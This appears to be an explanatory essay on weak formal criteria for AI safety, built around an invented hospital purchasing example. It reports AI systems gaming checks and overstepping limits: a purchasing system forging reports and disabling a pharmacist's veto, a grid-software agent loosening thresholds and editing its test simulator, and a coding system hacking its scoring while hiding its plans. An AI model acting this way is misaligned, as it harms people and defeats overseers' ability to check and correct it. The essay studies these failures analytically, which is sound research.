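# Formal criteria weaker than human values: what an AI system could be built to satisfy, and what that shows about safety

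## What a formal criterion is, and why a weak one might be enough

In AI safety research, a formal criterion is a condition or score for judging an AI system's behaviour, defined precisely enough to prove things about. The most ambitious criterion would state everything people want from the system, but nobody knows how to write that down. Researchers have therefore proposed weaker ones: the system should do as well as a well-motivated person would, let people correct it, change little in the world, or keep the probability of a catastrophe below some bound. These criteria are weak only in that they leave out part of what people want, and some are very hard to meet.

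A formal criterion is more precise than the written principles that AI developers already give their systems. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of the instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The instruction doesn't specify what helpfulness involves or how it relates to harm, so nobody can prove that a system given it will never recommend self-harm. Nor can anyone predict from a system's behaviour under two principles how it will behave once the developer adds a third. Precision also has a drawback, because somebody has to decide what to be precise about. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warns in *The steering problem* that when a problem is narrowed too far, most of the work and most of the opportunity for error lie in the narrowing.

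### Policies, true value and proxies

A policy is a rule that fixes what a system does in every situation it may meet. The rule may include chance, such as taking one action 70% of the time and another 30%. True value is how good an outcome is by the standards of the people concerned. The definition assumes that such a quantity exists, but not that anyone has written it down. A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for true value.

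A hypothetical hospital illustrates the difference. It puts an AI system in charge of purchasing, and the system can carry out one of five plans. Money saved and true value are measured in the same arbitrary unit.

| Plan | Money saved | True value | How often a human buyer would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| B: renegotiate contracts | 10 | +10 | 30% |
| C: switch to generic drugs after asking the pharmacist | 20 | +18 | 15% |
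| D: cut emergency stock | 40 | −30 | 4.9% |
| E: forge shortage reports and disable the pharmacist's veto | 100 | −1000 | 0.1% |

The hospital can read the savings from its accounts, but it has no record of the true value. That column can be filled in only because the example is invented. Since there is only one decision to make, a policy is either a choice of plan or a probability for each plan. The last column is therefore also a policy, that of the human buyer.

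S(x) is the money that plan x saves, and V(x) is its true value. A system that maximises savings picks the plan with the largest S(x), which is plan E, since 100 > 40 > 20 > 10 > 0. The hospital then gets a true value of V(E) = −1000, whereas plan C would have given it +18.

The system made no mistake. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treats such cases as a separate class of accidents, in which the designer wrote the wrong objective and maximising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". It describes two ways this can happen. In the first, the objective leaves out something that matters. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box will knock over a vase in its path. Plan D is like that, since the savings don't account for emergency stock. In the second, the objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose. A cleaning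 robot that earns reward for an office free of messes might switch off its own vision. Plan E is closer to this, because it corrupts the reports and the veto through which the hospital would notice that something was wrong.

Savings would have looked like a good proxy to anyone who checked it against past purchases. The human buyer chooses A, B or C 95% of the time, and across those three plans savings and true value rise together and never differ by more than 2. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove how little such agreement can be worth. In their simplest model the world has finitely many states. People assign each state x a value f(x) between 0 and 1, the trained system assigns it g(x), and the researchers deploy the system if f and g differ on at most a share β of the states. They count g as catastrophic if the expected value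 of f sinks to its lowest possible level as the system optimises g ever harder. Suppose people rate no state as perfect and are not indifferent between all of them. Then a catastrophic g can pass the test exactly when

β ≥ 1/|X|,

where |X| is the number of states. In other words, a test that tolerates even one wrong state can let a catastrophic system through.

Their illustration is a railway junction with two switches. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.0, the last being a crash. The system assigns the same values to the first three but 1.0 to the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and one such error among them is enough for a catastrophe. The result is slightly less bleak if people regard some states as perfect. When m states score 1 and f takes at least three different values, the threshold rises to (m + 1)/|X|. The theorem establishes that at least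 one g that passes is catastrophic. Weak criteria may still be enough, because the theorem doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a g, and it concerns the limit of unbounded optimisation.

One way to use that room is to give the system a condition to meet instead of a score to maximise. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a programme for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. It requires that a safety specification can, at least in principle, be satisfied completely, because complete satisfaction relieves the pressure to optimise. A system told to "save as much as possible" is always rewarded for saving more, whereas one told to "save at least 10" is finished once it has renegotiated the contracts. But plans D and E also save at least 10. The threshold removes the pressure towards E without forbidding it, so something else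 has to keep the system from choosing E.

### Why the full goal resists formalisation

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a specification that encodes everything humans might want in all contexts). Nobody is near level 7, for several reasons.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that values are complex, ambiguous and dependent on context, and that most of them are implicit, meaning that people rely on them in decisions without being aware of it. For example, a buyer who would never forge a shortage report has probably never listed "no forgery" among the aims of purchasing.

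Inferring the goal from people's behaviour does not solve this problem. The hospital's buyer does nothing half the time, although plan C is worth 18 more. The buyer may prefer to avoid the trouble, lack the time, or misjudge generic drugs, and the record of choices fits all three explanations. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a rule favouring simpler explanations cannot exclude the absurd hypothesis that people act to *minimise* the satisfaction of their preferences.

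Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a single number per outcome is the right way to represent human values. Some values may be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for trading one against the other, and people often construct a preference from reasons when they need one. The true-value column in the hospital table, for example, puts money and patient safety on one scale, which the hospital's staff might refuse to do.

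A formula also has to reflect someone's values, and a finance director, a pharmacist and a patient would fill in the column differently. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats the choice of whose values to use as a normative question, separate from the technical question of how to encode them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, calls disagreement over how AI systems should behave fundamentally unsolvable, but adds that institutions such as voting manage disagreement in ways people accept. It notes that even one person's preferences change over time, vary with context and sometimes contradict each other, so a formula that was right when the hospital wrote it could be wrong after the next drug shortage.

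None of this proves that the full goal cannot be stated formally. Even *The Specification Trap* (2025), a sustained critique of fixed value specifications, disclaims the view that values cannot be formally represented. Dalrymple and colleagues expect better AI to help, for instance by finding cases where two candidate specifications give different verdicts. For now, anyone who wants to prove things about a criterion has to use one that captures only part of the goal.

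### Three ways to ask for less

Whether a criterion weaker than human values is useful depends heavily on how hard the system optimises and whether people can still stop it. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an older argument about superintelligent AI, which he defines as AI vastly better than human experts at basically any cognitive task. According to this argument, nobody can contain or correct such a system, so any flaw in its long-term goals leads to a future with almost nothing of value. Only "complete alignment" is therefore enough, meaning that the system must fully share the values people would endorse in the limit of reflection.

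Carlsmith does not take the premises for granted. In his view, people may be able to limit the system's options, prohibitions such as "don't lie" may restrain it, and people should not give up on being able to shut it down. He therefore sets a lower bar: avoiding loss of control while gaining safe access to the main benefits of such AI, including help with the harder problems that remain. This seems to me the core of the case for weak criteria, but it shows only that they might be enough, because someone would still have to secure each of the restraints he lists. Cross and colleagues, who argue the pessimistic side, draw a compatible lesson from their theorems and recommend designs that limit optimisation pressure over reliance on pre-deployment training alone.

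A criterion can be weaker than human values because it excludes only some harms. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) separate what an AI system should achieve from what it must not do, and address only the latter. Negative rights, such as the right to life, protect people from interference and are widely accepted. They leave positive rights, such as a right to education, to states. Suppose the hospital forbids cutting emergency stock, forging documents and disabling the veto. Plans A, B and C remain, and a system that maximises savings among them picks C, which happens to be the best plan. If the hospital forgets to forbid cutting emergency stock, the same system picks D, at −30. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes this as the primary challenge for formal constraints, because it is hard to anticipate every class of unsafe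 action in open-ended environments.

A comparison with a person avoids the list. *The steering problem* poses the question whether, given human-level cognitive abilities that one can use without seeing inside them, one can write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities. The question contains no inventory of good and bad outcomes, because the imagined person supplies it. For the hospital, a crude version would require a plan at least as good as the human buyer's average, which is

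0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.15 × 18 + 0.049 × (−30) + 0.001 × (−1000) = 3.23.

Only Plans B and C clear that figure. This calculation is possible only in an invented example, because it uses the true-value column. The example also shows that the choice of person matters. This buyer cuts the emergency stock about once in twenty decisions, and a system that copied the buyer faithfully would do so too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a related standard, in which the system answers to the norms of a role, such as that of a good assistant, rather than to any one person's preferences.

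A criterion can also refer to what people would judge without stating the judgement. The hospital might require any plan to be one that its ethics board would approve if the board knew everything about it. This specifies who judges without specifying the verdict, and it would exclude plan E even if nobody had thought of forged reports. Similarly, in Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal, a behaviour respects human rights if and only if a specified system of adjudication would judge that it does. Most cases would never reach the adjudicators, so the AI system has to predict their verdict, and much of the difficulty then lies in making that prediction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives a machine the objective of realising human preferences but leaves it uncertain at first what they are, with human behaviour as the ultimate source of information. The most ambitious version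 is in Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He offered it as the first precise goal, to his knowledge, to meet a "not terrible" bar.

A criterion can also ask for too little. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" conditions, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety, such as the requirement that a system have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. In the hospital example, that leaves only plan A. A weak criterion is worth using only if it excludes the harms at issue, leaves the system something useful to do, survives small errors, refers to real things and can be checked.

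### Design target and yardstick

People can use the same criterion in two ways. Builders can treat it as a design target and choose or train a policy to satisfy it. People can also use it as a yardstick to assess an existing system, however that system came about. Dalrymple and colleagues intend the second use. They leave open how the core AI system is produced and consider only whether a verifier can show that the system, or its output, satisfies the specification.

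*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* borrows terms from systems engineering. A specification defines the behaviour people want. Verification gives grounds for believing that the system meets the specification, and validation makes sure that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society. A purchasing system that maximises savings passes verification against the specification "maximise savings", so the hospital's mistake was in validation.

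The distinction between the uses matters because a proxy that works fairly well as a measure can be a terrible target. Dalrymple and colleagues explain this with Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They say a proxy may track people's judgement of harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it under optimisation. Human buyers choose plan E once in a thousand decisions, so an auditor who compared them by savings would seldom go far wrong, but the system that maximises savings chooses plan E every time.

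A measure can become a target without anyone intending it. If the hospital rejects every version of its system that fails an audit, and keeps adjusting until one passes, it is optimising for the audit. The Singapore document reports a case of this from AI development, in which a system exploited weaknesses in how its programming work was scored and wrote "let's hack" as it did so. When the developer trained it to avoid plans to do this, it kept making them but learned to hide them.

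## What a criterion must capture before it can show safety

A proof that a system meets a criterion is reassuring only if meeting the criterion keeps people safe. That depends on five conditions: sufficiency, achievability, tolerance of error, connection to the world and checkability. The list is this report's own. Researchers discuss all five, but mostly one at a time and under other names.

### Sufficiency

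A criterion is sufficient if every policy that meets it avoids the harms it should exclude. This must hold for every policy because a proof that the system meets the criterion does not show which qualifying policy the system follows.

"Save money without breaking a listed rule" fails this condition, since a list that omits the emergency stock allows plan D. The hospital can add the missing rule, but the list will still cover only the failures the hospital has thought of. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this problem with incomplete contracts in economics. Contracts have gaps because covering every case is impossible or too expensive, and some deliberately leave gaps for an outside adjudicator to fill. The paper concludes that AI researchers should expect a lasting divergence between a system's objective and what people want, and design for it.

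A sensible list of requirements can omit something that seems obvious afterwards. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) describes hypothetical self-driving cars that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. The reward penalises accidents, driving below the legal speed and jerky movement, but the designers never specified that people should be able to use the service. One day all the cars stop, and when the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive off empty at exactly the legal speed.

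The same paper gives a definition that makes sufficiency precise. Let a verifier R_a assign 1 to every acceptable course of events and 0 to every catastrophic one. A reward R is (ε, δ)-aligned if, for every policy π whose expected reward is within ε of the maximum,

P(R_a = 1 | π) ≥ 1 − δ.

If anyone could write R_a as a computer program, the designer could easily achieve sufficiency by subtracting a huge penalty from the reward whenever R_a is 0. A penalty of 1,000 on plans D and E would lower their scores to −960 and −900, and plan C would win with 20. But people have an intuitive notion of R_a that they can't turn into code.

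### Achievability

A criterion can be sufficient merely because it is too strict. If no policy meets it, then no policy that meets it does harm. A criterion that only "do nothing" meets is nearly as bad, because doing nothing leaves the hospital no better off. Achievability therefore requires that at least one *useful* policy meets the criterion, and usefulness needs its own standard, such as beating the human buyer's average true value of 3.23.

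Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that the usual notion of misalignment fails here. As they read the literature, it sets ε and δ to zero, so no optimal policy may ever lead to a catastrophe. Suppose a company builds robotic cars that are safe, useful and comfortable and work exactly as designed, but professional drivers lose their jobs and social unrest follows. The verifier rejects that course of events, so the cars count as misaligned. By the same standard, so do the combustion engine and cattle farming, because both contribute to climate change. Since this definition counts all technology as misaligned, nobody can use it to choose between technologies.

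They propose to separate "strategic" from "agnostic" misalignment. A strategic learner changes the world while it is optimising its reward. An agnostic learner doesn't change the world during learning, and any harm comes later, as a side effect of deployment or through misuse. Formally, a learner counts as non-strategic if it learns in a simulator and the resulting policy is δ-aligned inside the simulator. They then prove that all learning from a fixed dataset is non-strategic. The learner's choices don't affect which examples come up, and the verifier checks only the examples, so its result is the same for every policy. If the data were acceptable to begin with, every policy passes.

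This makes the criterion achievable but leaves it far from sufficient for safety. A hospital could train a system on old records to predict how much each plan saves. The training changes nothing in the world, so the system is non-strategic. If the records contain one forged shortage report, the system may learn that plan E saves 100 and recommend it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that non-strategic learners can cause catastrophes, but they don't regard these as specifically AI problems. Patients could be harmed either way, but the objection is a good one. It suggests that a criterion should specify which harms it covers, rather than try to rule out every bad outcome.

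### Tolerance of error

People will make mistakes in writing any criterion, and systems will sometimes fail to meet it. A criterion tolerates error if small mistakes of either kind cause only small harm, even when a capable system searches for the highest score. The criterion in the hospital example tolerates both kinds poorly. A system that chooses plan C 99% of the time and plan E 1% of the time averages 0.99 × 18 − 0.01 × 1000 = 7.82, which is worse than always renegotiating contracts. In the finite model of Cross and colleagues, a criterion that is wrong about one state can be enough for a catastrophe. They prove something similar for worlds that vary continuously, where some catastrophic proxy passes the test however small a disagreement the test tolerates and however rarely it lets a proxy exceed that limit. The proxy they construct has a very narrow spike in score where true value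 is lowest.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the more natural mistake of using a proxy that leaves something out. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy covers only J < L of them, and a robot gradually raises the proxy score as far as resources allow. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could still trade some of it for a higher proxy score.

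Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where true value is 16, and each attribute has a floor of 0. The proxy is ad revenue plus engagement quality. As the system increases the proxy, it can pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), where true value reaches its maximum of 20. The proxy is only 10 there, so the system continues to about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). The proxy and true value are then both about 14.14, which leaves true value lower than at the start.

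That loss is modest because the floors are at 0. The main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. The set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact for every u, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also have a low enough floor, meaning that it can get bad enough. Under these conditions, fully optimising the proxy brings true value down to u or lower, for any u. The theorem doesn't establish how soon the decline begins, and it applies to a proxy that nobody ever changes.

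Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how much depends on that last assumption. If people can replace the proxy or switch the robot off, but prepare for the worst possible robot, their best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately, which is "do nothing" again. They can do better if the robot wastes no resources. The proxy should then contain the attributes that currently yield the most value per unit of resource. In the example, an attribute at level s yields 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for ad revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for the other two, so the proxy was a good choice at first. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four yields are equal, and people should stop or choose a new proxy. This requires that they notice in time and that the robot doesn't prevent the change.

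Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe to optimise along any path at all. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected true value and the expected proxy score of policy π. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if a step that improves it can make things worse. For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores the worse of two sets of clean rooms higher. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

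Their main theorem is that if the set includes all policies, including those that involve chance, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as true value does or give them all the same score. The same holds when the set is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. The hospital's three harmless plans show why. Savings rank A, B and C as true value does, so savings are unhackable on those three plans. Suppose the system can also choose C with probability λ and A otherwise. This mixture matches plan B's savings at λ = 10/20 = 0.5, but matches its true value only at λ = 10/18 ≈ 0.56. Between those values, the mixture saves more than plan B but has a lower true value. At λ = 0.53, for example, it saves 10.6 and has a true value of 9.54, while both figures are 10 for plan B.

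For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues claim that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to true value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's conditions by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts record how often it is expected to take each action in each state. The visit counts of plan A, plan C and an even mixture of the two do lie on one line. Any score therefore ranks the three in one order, in the reverse order or all equal, so no such proxy exists for them.

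The example also shows how little hackability may matter. Savings are hackable on mixtures of A, B and C, but the reversal above loses less than half a unit, and a system that maximises savings over those mixtures picks plan C, which is the best plan. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their definition is also symmetric, so a proxy counts as hackable if it undervalues a very good outcome that the system is unlikely to find, such as a dishwashing robot coming across a solution to climate change.

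Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make stronger assumptions and reach a more alarming conclusion. They study fixed objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the system brings them about. The system knows its environment fully and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score. They use two points of comparison. An untrained robot that falls over and lies there is useless but harmless, and its true value is the upper point. The lower point, which they take to be near zero, is the true value that results when a fully informed system optimises an objective unrelated to anything people want. A catastrophe is a true value below a threshold V† somewhere between the two. To stay at or above V†, the proxy must contain at least

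(1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/v) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − v))]

bits of information about true value. Here v is the lower point plus half a standard deviation, and p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taken for whichever outcome is easiest.

With V† = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the bracket is about 2.33 and the bound is 2.33 million bits, a small file of roughly 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive amount because they count a whole history of prompts, data and logs as one outcome. Specifying one history might take terabytes, and since any given history is probably unattainable, a designer would need millions or billions of alternatives. The formula is proved, but the claim of impossibility depends on these estimates.

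The first theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a blackout on Monday is bad would reveal nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. In a second theorem, outcomes fall into known groups that share a value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays just as large in this case, but only if all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable and the environment involves no chance. Human values are surely more regular than the first theorem assumes, but how much that regularity would reduce the requirement is an open question.

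Their abstract claims that the results apply to any objective from modern industrial AI development. They qualify this in the conclusion, noting that developers often stop training early and deploy a system whose parameters no longer change, and that such a system isn't explicitly optimising an outcome-based objective. They leave to future work when such a system is safe and whether continually updating the objective avoids catastrophe. They also prove that, under a mild condition and for any positive budget of bits, some proxy combined with some limited strength of optimisation beats the harmless starting point, but they don't give a way to find the right strength. Skalse and colleagues also look to alternatives to full optimisation, including quantilizers, which choose at random from the better options instead of taking the best.

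### From a mismatch to a harmful policy

A mismatch between proxy and true value is therefore dangerous only if optimising the proxy selects policies that people can't accept. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that it is hard to define a "good" proxy, and offers a definition closer to this condition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates that definition, which applies only to proxies that correlate with true value under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the reference policy.

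The reference policy here is a buyer who sticks to plans A, B and C in the old proportions, which gives an average true value of 6. If only those three plans are available, the savings maximiser picks C, which has a true value of 18, and the proxy is not hackable. If plans D and E are added, the maximiser picks E, which has a true value of −1000, even though the proxy and its correlation with true value under the reference policy haven't changed.

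This definition considers only the policy that scores highest on the proxy, and a real system may stop short of it. The chosen policy must also have some way of causing the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that research on specification errors can establish particular ways of failing but doesn't by itself yield a probability of extinction. Anyone arguing for such a probability would also have to explain why nobody intervened and why people couldn't recover.

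### Connection to the world

A criterion consists of symbols, and a proof about those symbols protects people only if the symbols refer to the things the system's actions affect. Suppose a hospital requires a system to prevent drug shortages and measures shortages by the reports on file. A system that controls the reports can meet the criterion even when the shelves are empty.

Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

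Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function could in principle forbid all such tampering if the description of the world includes the tampering's effects. But descriptions leave things out. In the framework of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a function μ maps every state of the real world to a state of the simulator. If μ maps both "full shelves" and "empty shelves with forged reports" to the simulator state "no shortage", nothing proved in the simulator can distinguish them. Learned models have a similar problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves an impossibility result for them that parallels the one for proxies, and finds no counterpart to the reassuring theorem about finite sets of policies.

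The connection can also break after people have chosen the criterion. *The Specification Trap* includes this problem in a general argument against fixed specifications of human values. The argument combines three problems. Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose. Some values have no common scale, so no single score can represent them all. And a capable system changes the world for which its designers wrote the specification. For example, developers might train a system to be "transparent", meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. Later the system might become able to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. The specification doesn't determine whether the system should then give clear explanations or faithful ones.

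Each of these problems has partial remedies, but the paper argues that the remedies undermine one another. A designer can respect plural values by keeping several objectives instead of one score, but the system must still weight them to pick a single action, and no data about human choices can supply that weighting. Meanwhile, the system's operation changes what the objectives mean. The paper locates the problem at "closure", the point where a specification stops responding to what it governs. According to the paper, regular updates don't solve this, because the system optimises against each fixed version until the next update.

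*The Specification Trap* acknowledges that it doesn't prove every fixed specification must fail, and it accepts fixed specifications for bounded tools that people monitor. Part of its argument doesn't apply to weak criteria. For example, "Never disable the pharmacist's veto" requires no common scale of values and doesn't involve deriving ethics from behaviour. But such a criterion can still stop working when circumstances change. If the pharmacist comes to rely on summaries that the system writes, the veto can stay in place and protect nobody. Keeping the specification open to revision also creates more work, because a proof covers only one version of a criterion and someone has to redo it after every revision.

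### Checkability

A criterion is of no practical use if people can't find out whether a given system meets it, even if it is sufficient, achievable, tolerant of error and well connected to the world. For example, "Choose only plans with a true value above 3.23" would be a good rule for the hospital, but the hospital can't check whether a system follows it because it has no record of true value.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that people could check a policy by sampling its behaviour, if they can recognise an unacceptable course of events when they see one. A person judges m runs of the policy in a simulator. If more than a share δ of all runs would be unacceptable, the chance that every sampled run looks fine is at most (1 − δ)^m, which is less than e^(−δm). Taking m ≥ ln(1/ν)/δ pushes this chance below ν. For δ = 0.001 and ν = 0.05, that means about 3,000 runs without a failure. If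 the tolerable rate is one in a million, the person has to judge about 3 million runs.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about the person is the weak point. They imagine a chatbot that is rewarded for making people happy and learns that people are happier when they are less intelligent. If the simulator doesn't represent intelligence explicitly, a reviewer sees only that users are happy. Running the same test in the real world would avoid the simulator's omissions, but the tests themselves could cause the harm. Examining the system's internals instead of sampling its behaviour runs into computational limits, which a later section covers.

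### How precise a definition has to be

All five conditions presuppose an exactly stated criterion. In 2018 Christiano defended a definition of alignment that he called extremely imprecise: an AI system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition concerns motive and leaves out knowledge and ability. An assistant who buys apples because of a mistaken belief that the operator prefers them to oranges is still aligned. In the hospital, a system that cuts the emergency stock because it wrongly believes there is a second store would still be aligned, since it is trying to do what the operator wants, but a system that disables the pharmacist's veto so that nobody can object would not be.

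The computer engineer Wei Dai asked for a formal definition of alignment, because the existing one relied on a system "trying" to do what people want. He argued that a system can be wrong about what people want in many ways and to many degrees, and the definition doesn't specify when the errors are so bad that it no longer makes sense to call the system "trying". His best reason was that readers may understand alignment more broadly than a researcher who claims that a method can achieve it. They would then believe that the method solves problems it never addressed, which could lead to serious policy errors. As a candidate definition, Dai suggested that a system is X% aligned if, with unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible.

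Christiano replied that this describes the wrong situation. A system's behaviour with unlimited computation reveals little about its behaviour with the computation it really has, and many important difficulties, such as a poor understanding of the people it serves, disappear when computation is unlimited. He also thought that no system could know every relevant fact and so avoid every serious mistake. Any usable definition must therefore allow for some mistakes, and nobody had a convincing one that did. His best reason for waiting was that precision would be easier after progress on the problem itself, and a formula chosen too early could direct research at the wrong target.

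Christiano's position is reasonable for someone deciding what to work on, since a rough description can pick out a promising problem. It is much less adequate for certifying a system, because there is no agreed test for whether a system is "trying", and a system that passed one could still make a catastrophic mistake. Dai's formula is more exact but no easier to check, because running the test would take unlimited computing power.

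## Defining the whole goal indirectly, through what people would conclude on reflection

A designer who can't write down what people want may still be able to write down a procedure for finding out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. The designer defines the goal as whatever some person or group would value under idealised conditions. This goal covers everything people want, and it counts as a weak criterion only because the formula doesn't specify what that is.

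### Christiano's formula

In 2012 Christiano turned the idea into a precise definition and summarised it in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*. The definition combines a person, a computer and an answer. Readers raised many of the main objections to it in the discussion that followed.

The person is H, a mathematical model of one particular human brain. The designer records data about the brain and defines H as the model that a brute-force search would find to explain them. Nobody has to run the search, because the formula only requires that the search have a definite result.

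The computer, T, is an idealised machine with unlimited time and memory. It is easy to define because we can use either a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) or a version of the programming language Python that never runs out of memory.

The formula then lets H use T. The person can build a pleasant place to work, create copies of themselves or other people as colleagues, and study the question for centuries. Eventually the person enters an answer, which defines U, the quantity the AI system tries to maximise.

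In the simplest version, the answer is a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. *Indirect decision theory*, on the reference site Arbital, defines U(w) as how good the author would judge a world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. In Christiano's version, the answer is a single number. The AI system can affect that number because the person can use T to simulate or reason about the system, and can make the number depend on how well it behaves. The person could also reward the system for replacing itself with a different kind of system.

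Suppose the hospital builds such a formula from a January recording of its pharmacist's brain. If the purchasing system drugs or deceives her in March, U stays the same, because H comes from the January recording. The system would therefore gain nothing by corrupting her judgement, whereas a system that maximised her approval would gain a lot. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* similarly requires that, under any account of value, a pill that changes what a person thinks is right should not change what is right.

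### Defined but not computed

No computer could run this deliberation in full. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay, compares U with the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition fits on one line, but nobody could count the primes. People can still estimate the number, because the prime number theorem implies that roughly one in 8.8 × 10²⁹ numbers in that range is prime.

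An AI system could treat U in the same way and choose the action with the highest expected U. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the purchasing system is 90% confident that the pharmacist would end up scoring plan C (generic drugs) at 0.8 and plan E (forged reports) at 0. It assigns the other 10% to her scoring them at 0.6 and 1. Plan C then has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78, and plan E has 0.1. The system picks C without simulating her deliberation. But the choice depends on the 90% estimate, and we have no theorem about the results of centuries of human thought from which to derive it.

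Christiano's "not terrible" bar for the formula is modest. A goal meets it if pursuing the goal without caveats or restrictions doesn't *obviously* lead to terrible consequences. The consequences could still be terrible in ways that aren't obvious, and meeting the bar doesn't imply that anyone could build a system that pursues U. Christiano didn't consider the formula an adequate solution, and he wrote in the summary that nobody would want to run an AI with these values. He thought its advantage was that people could state their objections to it concretely.

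*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* (2012) objects that the formula makes only the delegation precise and leaves simulated people to figure out how to work out human values, when researchers could study human decision-making directly. Christiano's reason for delegating was that if a catastrophe threatens, people should spend their effort on avoiding it and leave the philosophy to someone on "a more relaxed schedule". That is a good reason only if the simulated people would do the philosophy well.

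### Humanity's volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had already proposed a goal of this kind, but for all of humanity and without a formula. In its opening example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. Their wishes count only to the extent that they agree.

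Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. "Spread" is unpredictability, "muddle" is self-contradiction, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. He also wants the system to require much less certainty for a prohibition than for a positive instruction. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. That may not be a reason to fill the world with cheesecake, but it is probably a reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

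This design has a safeguard that Christiano's formula lacks. When spread and muddle grow too large, the system leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down. Yudkowsky also intends the extrapolation only as a starting point. It would be used to find out what people want in its place, and could then replace itself. However, he calls his three quantities ad hoc and gives no equation for any of them, so nobody can yet prove that a system follows humanity's volition. He later came to favour a more limited task for the first AI system that surpasses people.

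### Questions that nobody asked

The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, replaces the brain model with an event in the real world. Tamsin Leake developed it at Orthogonal, a research organisation that pursues what it calls formal-goal alignment. Orthogonal plans to write a fully mathematical goal that would lead to good worlds if a system pursued it, and then to design an AI that takes such a goal as input. A goal written in human concepts could change meaning as the system's picture of the world changes, and Orthogonal hopes that a mathematical goal would not.

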